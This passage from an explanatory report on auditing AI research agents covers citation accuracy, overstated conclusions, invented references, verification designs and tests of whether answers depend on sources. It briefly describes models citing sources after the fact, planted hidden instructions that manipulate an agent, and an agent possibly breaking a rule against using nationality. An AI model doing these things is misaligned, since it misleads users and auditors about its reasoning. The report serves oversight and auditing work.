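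The 31% also includes answers that gave no source, so subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a precision or recall score. The figure is also getting old. It dates from October 2025, although Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still quoting the October figures in July 2026.

### Research agents that write long reports

Research agents search the web and write long reports with dozens of citations. In the 2025 audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, between 40% and 80% of these agents' citations were accurate. In reports by You.com's research agent, 74.6% of statements had no support in any source the report listed, compared with 97.5% for Perplexity's agent. The researchers could not retrieve about 15% of the web pages, so a statement whose only support was behind a paywall might have counted as unsupported.

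Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, gave 14 models web search and 130 research questions. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
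| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and glances at the pages would therefore get too favourable an impression. The scoring in the last column may be somewhat harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, Onweller and colleagues applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, but it may have been intended only for the last one.

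When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims supported by their cited sources fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have too many sources, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

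Hirsch and colleagues looked for the point at which errors enter a report. They studied three open-source systems in which some agents search and take notes while a main agent assembles the report. By comparing what each agent wrote with what it had received, they identified four kinds of error:

- **Hallucination:** nothing the agent received fully supports the sentence.
- **Reliance on uncited input:** the sentence matches a note that had no citation.
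- **Uncited output:** the agent received a citation but left it out.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent passed on only some of the citations that the sentence needs.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, the main agent introduced 84.7% of the errors in the final reports. About 31% of the main agent's errors were hallucinations and the rest were citation mistakes, so the information often matched the agent's notes even though a reader could not trace it. Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences, while the AI-Q agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0%.

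### Conclusions that are stronger than the evidence

A report can pass a check of its individual citations and still overstate its conclusions. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. They measure it in four steps:

1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions.
2. For each conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches them for evidence that limits or contradicts it.
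3. A model groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point appear together.
4. A judge scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

In one example, a report claimed that a method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of training on data that differs between institutions. The evidence showed that the method only reduced the problem, and the claim scored 5. The table gives results for ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions.

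| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Two people scored 73 of the claims. The judge gave the same score as one of them in 56% of cases and came within one point in 93%, almost as often as the two people did with each other (58% and 96%). But that person agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more, so the middle column may overstate the problem.

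One likely cause is that the agents rarely read the documents they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search-result extracts, typically about 585 characters long, which may omit a study's limitations. An auditor can tell from the harness's log which cited documents an agent didn't open, because opening a page is a tool call.

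To test the explanation, Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of claims that scored 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone helped much less.

### References that do not exist

Some citations link to pages that do not exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers from 10 systems, most of them now old. They classed a link as invented if it did not load and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of the page.

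| System | Links that did not load | Links classed as invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

In the last column, a real page counts as invented if it has gone offline and the archive never copied it. Rao and colleagues' description of these rates as lower bounds is therefore doubtful.

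Dead links are relatively easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers, the share of links that did not load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

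Invented references have also entered the scientific literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. This figure doesn't give the error rate of any one system, because people used many different tools and chose what to submit.

Detecting invented references is itself prone to error. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in survey papers about language models were invented. In a later version, rereading the reference lists of 50 surveys from their source files lowered the estimate to about 0.14%. Most of the original figure came from mistakes in extracting and classifying the references. The remaining invented references combine parts of real ones, so they can pass a quick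 check.

### Building support into the answer

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence, because a log of actions often doesn't show which source supports which claim. Several designs create these links as the agent writes or check them before the user sees the answer.

**Quotation by pointer.** Willison (2024) describes a method by Matt Yeung called deterministic quoting, in which the model chooses a passage but never retypes it. In the invoice run, it could work like this:

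1. The harness gives every sentence in the contract an identifier, such as 7.1 and 7.2 for the two sentences of clause 7.
2. The model writes its answer and puts the identifier 7.1 where it wants a quotation.
3. Ordinary software looks up sentence 7.1, copies it into the answer and displays it in a style reserved for exact quotations.

The model cannot change the quotation or invent a passage, but it can still choose a misleading one. Sentence 7.1 sets the cap at €250,000, but 7.2 excludes tax. A reader who saw only 7.1 would misunderstand the cap, even though the quotation is accurate. Showing the whole clause would help here, but not if the exclusion were in a separate schedule.

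A simpler design lets the model retype the quotation and has software search for the same words in the source. Windisch tested this design on biomedical texts in *Show Your Work*. The models gave valid quotations in 83.3% to 91.2% of runs, but the evidence supported only 48.0% to 78.8% of the predictions it accompanied. Discarding the unsupported predictions improved accuracy but left fewer predictions.

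A model can also insert figures by reference. Instead of typing €262,400, it writes a placeholder such as `{invoice_total}`, and the harness replaces it with the value from the program or database. This prevents miscopied digits. But if the database has separate fields for totals with and without tax, the model can choose the wrong one, and the answer will give an accurate figure for the wrong quantity. The model also writes the words around the figure, so it could still describe a total for 2024 as the total for 2025.

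Some developers offer built-in citation features. According to Onweller and colleagues, Anthropic's Citations feature returns references that identify the exact characters in the source document, so an auditor can go straight to the relevant sentence in a long contract. Onweller and colleagues point out that such features generate citations but do not evaluate them, so the cited sentence may not support the claim.

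Before a system releases an answer, a separate step can compare each claim with its cited source and correct or remove any that the source doesn't support. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested a system with a citation-repair step on scientific questions. The system scored higher than GPT-5.5 (0.417) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.528) on citation faithfulness, but lower than both on answer relevance.

Developers can also prevent some errors earlier. Hirsch and colleagues told the main agent not to use uncited information and gave it passages from the sources instead of another agent's notes. These changes raised citation recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7 points without making the reports worse.

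Citations have to be checked after the last edit, because revision can damage them. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's research agent lost an average of 7.0 supported claims and 11.2 citations when it revised its reports. After the Sonar research agent reviewed its own work, 68% of its reports had no citations.

| Design | Error it removes | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation by pointer | Altered or invented quotations | Accurate quotations out of context |
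| Values by reference | Miscopied figures | The wrong field or a wrong description |
| Citation features | Vague references to a whole document | Passages that do not support the claim |
| Link checks | Most dead or invented links | Working links to unsupportive pages |
| Claim checks | Many unsupported claims | The judge's mistakes |

### Contrary sources that the answer omits

All of these designs start from the sources cited in the answer, so they cannot reveal a source that the agent left out. If the agent cited clause 7 but not the amendment that raised the cap to €270,000, its citations could still support every claim. Precision and recall would then both be 100%, even though the supplier was within the cap.

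Narayanan Venkit and colleagues measured a related problem using debate questions worded to favour one side. They counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. OpenAI's research agent with GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of these questions, and Copilot's to 94.8%. The test works without a list of the missing sources, but only for questions with recognisable sides.

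The method of Singha Roy and colleagues does search for contrary evidence, but only in documents that the report cites, so it would also miss the amendment. A checker could instead use the harness's log to search everything the agent retrieved. If the agent never retrieved the amendment, the checker would have to run its own search for changes to clause 7.

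## Whether the answer depended on the source or tool result

A citation can be accurate even if the agent never used the source. Suppose the search returned clause 7 and an email in which the supplier mentioned the €250,000 cap. If the agent took the figure from the email and then cited clause 7, the clause would support the claim, but the agent would have given the same answer without it.

An answer depends on a source or tool result if it would have been different without it. Because models choose tokens partly at random, the comparison is usually between probabilities. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines the effect of a document d on a claim c as

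effect = Pr(c | d present) − Pr(c | d removed)

If the agent finds the invoices over the cap in 95 of 100 runs with clause 7 in its input and in 15 of 100 runs without it, the effect is about 0.80. An effect near zero means the answer did not depend on clause 7, given everything else in the input.

### Support and dependence

Support and dependence can occur together or separately.

| | The answer depended on clause 7 | The answer did not depend on clause 7 |
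|---|---|---|
| **Clause 7 supports the claim** | The agent read the cap in clause 7 and cited it | The agent took the cap from the email and cited clause 7 afterwards |
| **Clause 7 does not support the claim** | The agent misread clause 7, which excludes tax, and wrote that the cap includes it | The agent took a claim about repayment from the email and cited clause 7, which does not mention repayment |

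An auditor who reads clause 7 can tell whether it supports the answer (the row), but not whether it influenced the answer (the column). *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved passages.) Only the top left cell meets both conditions. The bottom left cell matters to an auditor tracing a mistake, because the misread clause caused it.

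### Citations added after the fact

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for answering first and then finding a passage to cite. Their test for it would work like this on the invoice answer:

1. The agent writes that the cap is €250,000 and cites clause 7.
2. The researcher adds "€250,000" to the end of clause 3, which sets payment dates and which the agent did not cite.
3. The agent answers again. If it now cites clause 3 for the cap, its citation followed the wording, since clause 3 still says nothing about a cap.

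They ran the test on Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. The questions came from real users, and the passages came from Wikipedia. When the model repeated its original statement, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if the search had returned it but the model had not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

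Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalised, and *The Deterministic Horizon* repeats the figure. The experiment does not support that summary, because it measured how often the model cited a passage that researchers had altered to attract a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that a model adds after the fact.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control that measured how often the model cites the passage when it is unaltered. The model almost never cited an unaltered passage that it had not cited before, so the altered words must have caused the new citations. This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia questions and for 2.9% on web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath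 Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added four words of its answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its input.

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Because the model had cited all of these before the alteration, the fact that it cited 79% to 90% of them again afterward is not alarming in itself. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the same statement, the rate fell to between 11% and 20%.

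They also tested three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on web text. The test could reliably detect differences of about 7 points, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The agents also had to answer from the same five passages without searching, although they had learned to answer by searching.

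A citation that moves is evidence that the model matched words when choosing what to cite. It does not establish where the answer came from, because the model may have read the answer in the original passage both times. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the altered passage, once it contains the words, could also count as following the instruction to answer from the passages. They have not checked by hand how often this is the case.

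Evidence from inside a model makes word matching more plausible. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) intervened on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as it answered questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. Strengthening the parts of the model involved in citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. This suggests that the model can decide what to cite partly independently of what to answer, though the main experiments covered one small model and simple questions.

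### Deleting parts of the input

To find out which sources an answer depended on, a researcher can delete parts of the input and measure the effect. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in five steps:

1. Split the input documents into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection of sources, and repeat this with other random selections.
3. After each deletion, calculate the probability p that the model would write the original statement. This does not require the model to write a new answer.
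4. Convert each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a linear formula better than probabilities between 0 and 1.
5. Fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the sources that remained.

For three sources, the formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃

Each v is 1 if the source was present and 0 if the researcher deleted it. Each w is the source's weight, used to estimate its influence, and b is the log-odds when all three sources are missing.

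Suppose the statement is "the cap is €250,000" and the sources are clause 1, which names the parties, clause 3, which covers payment dates, and clause 7. The probabilities in the table are invented, and they are the same with or without clause 3.

| Clause 1 | Clause 7 | Probability of the statement | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 95% | 3 |
| Deleted | Present | 88% | 2 |
| Present | Deleted | 5% | −3 |
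| Deleted | Deleted | 2% | −4 |

Adding clause 7 raises the log-odds by 6 whether or not clause 1 is present, so clause 7 has a weight of 6. Clause 1 has a weight of 1, clause 3 has a weight of 0, and b is −4. Adding clause 7 therefore multiplies the odds of the statement by e⁶, or about 400.

The method fits a sparse formula by penalising large weights and setting many small ones to exactly zero. In this example, the penalty might remove clause 1. Sparsity works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it greatly reduces the number of deletions needed. In one example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 random deletions were enough for an input of 98 sentences, whereas deleting each sentence in turn would have taken 98.

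Shapley values average a source's effect over every order in which the sources could be added. They are more thorough but become impractical as documents are added, because the number of possible subsets grows from eight with three documents to more than a million with 20. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that this limits the calculation to small numbers of documents.

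Deletion can also help an auditor find text that manipulated an agent. When hidden instructions that Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted in the input changed a model's response, the method ranked those instructions as the most influential source in more than 95% of cases. But the method requires the model's probability for a fixed piece of text. If a developer's interface returns only finished answers, the auditor has to run the agent many times after each deletion and count the results.

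### Sources that contain the same fact

Deletion tests can fail when two sources contain the same information. Suppose the model gives the statement a 95% probability if its input contains clause 7, the email or both, and 5% if it contains neither. Deleting either one alone leaves the probability at 95%, so an auditor who tests them one at a time would conclude that the answer depended on neither.

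Random deletions sometimes remove both Clause 7 and the email, so ContextCite would detect an effect but split it between them. Clause 7 raises the log-odds by 6 when the email is missing and by 0 when it is present, so its fitted weight would be the average, 3. The email would get the same weight. An auditor might then underestimate how much the answer depended on the cap.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured the problem in long documents with charts and tables, such as financial reports. In one set of questions, 19.5% relied on a fact that also appeared outside the place annotators had marked. For each of four models, the researchers took 25 to 32 of these questions that the model had answered correctly and covered up the evidence. Between 76% and 94% of the answers remained correct when they covered only the marked place, compared with 20% to 53% when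 they covered every copy they knew of. For 41% to 56% of the answers, covering only the marked place would not have revealed that the answer depended on the fact.

The remedy is to delete all the copies together. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for copies. Covering the ones it found produced 78% of the additional effect of covering those found by annotation. The search missed many copies, and annotation also missed some.

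Even deleting every copy cannot show which one the model used. In the invoice run, the auditor could establish that the answer depended on the cap, but not whether the agent took it from clause 7 or the email. Changing the email's figure to €300,000 would not settle this either. If the agent then reported €300,000, the auditor would know that it uses the email's figure when the two conflict, but they did not conflict in the original run.

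### Faster methods and longer runs

Repeating the deletions for every answer takes a lot of computation. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) avoids this by using attention weights, which a model computes anyway to determine how much it draws on each earlier token. A simple average of these weights is unreliable, so the paper's method, AT2, first runs deletions on training examples to learn which sets of attention weights predict the effects of deletion. It can then estimate the influence of sources on new answers without deleting anything. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that use many deletions and several times more efficient, but the auditor needs access to the attention weights. AT2 can also estimate which parts of a model's written reasoning influenced its answer. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar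 idea to regions of an image.

An agent's answer is also harder to trace because the agent often restates information before using it. In the invoice run, a method that looks for the most influential text only once may trace the €12,400 no further back than the program's total.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) therefore repeats the search at each step. The system finds the earlier messages that most influenced a claim, then looks for what influenced those messages, and continues until it reaches information from the user or the system prompt. When it reaches a tool result, it moves to the call that requested it. In one example, an airline agent told a customer that travel insurance would give a full refund. A single search pointed to a tool result that confirmed the cancellation but didn't mention insurance. The repeated search led back to the customer's health reason for cancelling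 and the booking's insurance record. Across four open-weight models, the repeated search found 82% to 94% of the original sources, compared with 11% to 38% for a single search.

These scores are not direct evidence of what caused a model's answer. Language models wrote most of the reference answers, and people checked a sample. Some of the conversations came from GPT-4.1, but a different model analysed them, so the results indicate which messages contained the relevant information, not what influenced GPT-4.1.

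### Tool calls that change nothing

Likewise, an answer depended on a tool result if it would have been different had the tool returned something else, or nothing. To test whether the answer in the invoice run depended on the database result, an auditor would restart the run at step 5 with a different result. Deleting the 12 invoices from the finished trace would not be enough, because their amounts would remain in the program the agent wrote in step 6.

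Two studies of models that work with images suggest that many tool calls make no difference. Such models might use tools to enlarge part of a picture or read its text. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two of these agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, each with the same agent told not to use tools and with a separate model trained without tools. For 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, at least one of these alternatives also succeeded. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. In one case, an agent asked about the material of a glove wrote code that only displayed the original image again.

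The overlap does not directly measure dependence, because one of the alternatives was a different model. For the questions on which an agent had called a tool, Guo and colleagues also compared the agent with and without tools.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% |
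| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% |

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested individual tool calls by asking an agent based on Qwen3-VL-30B for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. The call left the answer unchanged in 78.3% of cases, corrected it in 11.8% and made it wrong in 9.9%. This comparison can miss delayed effects, since a call may return something that becomes useful only after a later one. But when the researchers added a small program that predicted which calls were worth making and skipped the rest, calls per question fell from 2.73 to 1.02 and average accuracy held up, so most of the skipped calls were probably unnecessary.

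An answer can also depend too much on a tool. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues showed the model an image containing an object and told it that a detector had found no such object. The model's estimated probability that the object was visible averaged 14%, compared with 99% when the detector's message was correct. An auditor who establishes that an answer depended on a tool therefore still has to check the tool's output.

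Developers can train agents to make more useful tool calls. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) has the model judge whether each image a tool returns is helpful, meaning that it shows what the question asks about. The system discards images judged unhelpful, and training gives a larger reward when more of the calls were helpful. This tests whether an image is relevant more than whether the answer depended on it, because the model may already have seen the same thing in the original picture.

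The rates from these image studies probably do not apply to the invoice run. An agent can often see the answer in a picture without enlarging it, but it cannot know a supplier's private invoices without the database. However, a capable model could add the 12 numbers in step 7 itself, so the answer might not depend on the program. The call would still be useful, because an auditor can rerun the program and check the total.

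### Answers that come from training data

An answer may also come from what the model learned in training. If deleting every retrieved passage hardly changes the probability the model assigns to a statement, the model probably did not need the passages. In the invoice run, this might be true of a general remark such as "companies usually assign an invoice to the year of its date", even if the agent cited a source for it.

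Finding the training document behind such a remark is much harder. OLMoTrace, a tool the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches the training data of the institute's OLMo models for passages that match part of an answer word for word. It needs the full training data, which most developers do not publish. A match shows that the words were in the data and, for a distinctive sentence, suggests that the model may have memorised it.

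However, a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. The model might have produced the same words without that document, because it had learned the fact from hundreds of others or because the phrase is common. A document that explains the same rule in different words could also have influenced the answer without producing a match. To test this, researchers would have to retrain the model without the document and its copies and see whether the answer changed. That would take far too much computation to do for each answer from a large model.

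### When an auditor needs to establish dependence

To judge a claim, an auditor usually needs to check only whether the source supports it. If clause 7 sets the cap at €250,000 and no amendment changes it, an agent's claim that the cap is €250,000 is right wherever the agent found the figure. Testing whether the agent relied on the clause would add work without changing the verdict.

Dependence matters when the auditor has to judge how the agent decided. A company might require agents to take contract terms only from signed contracts. An agent that relied on the email would have broken the rule even though the figure was right, and it might copy a wrong figure from the next email. Dependence also matters when a source turns out to be false. If someone discovers that the database returned duplicate invoices for a month, the company needs to know which of that month's answers would have been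 different without the duplicates, and citations alone would not identify them.

The question is hardest for the bank that forbids its agent to consider nationality. Suppose an auditor runs a refused application 100 times with the applicant's nationality and 100 times without it, and the agent refuses 80 times and 60 times, respectively. If these rates are accurate, nationality made the difference in at least 20 of every 80 refusals, or 25%, which is strong evidence that the agent does not follow the rule. The auditor would also have to remove other details that reveal nationality, such as place of birth, or the test could understate the effect. But the result describes the agent's behaviour over many runs, so the auditor still could not tell the applicant whether nationality had decided the original refusal.
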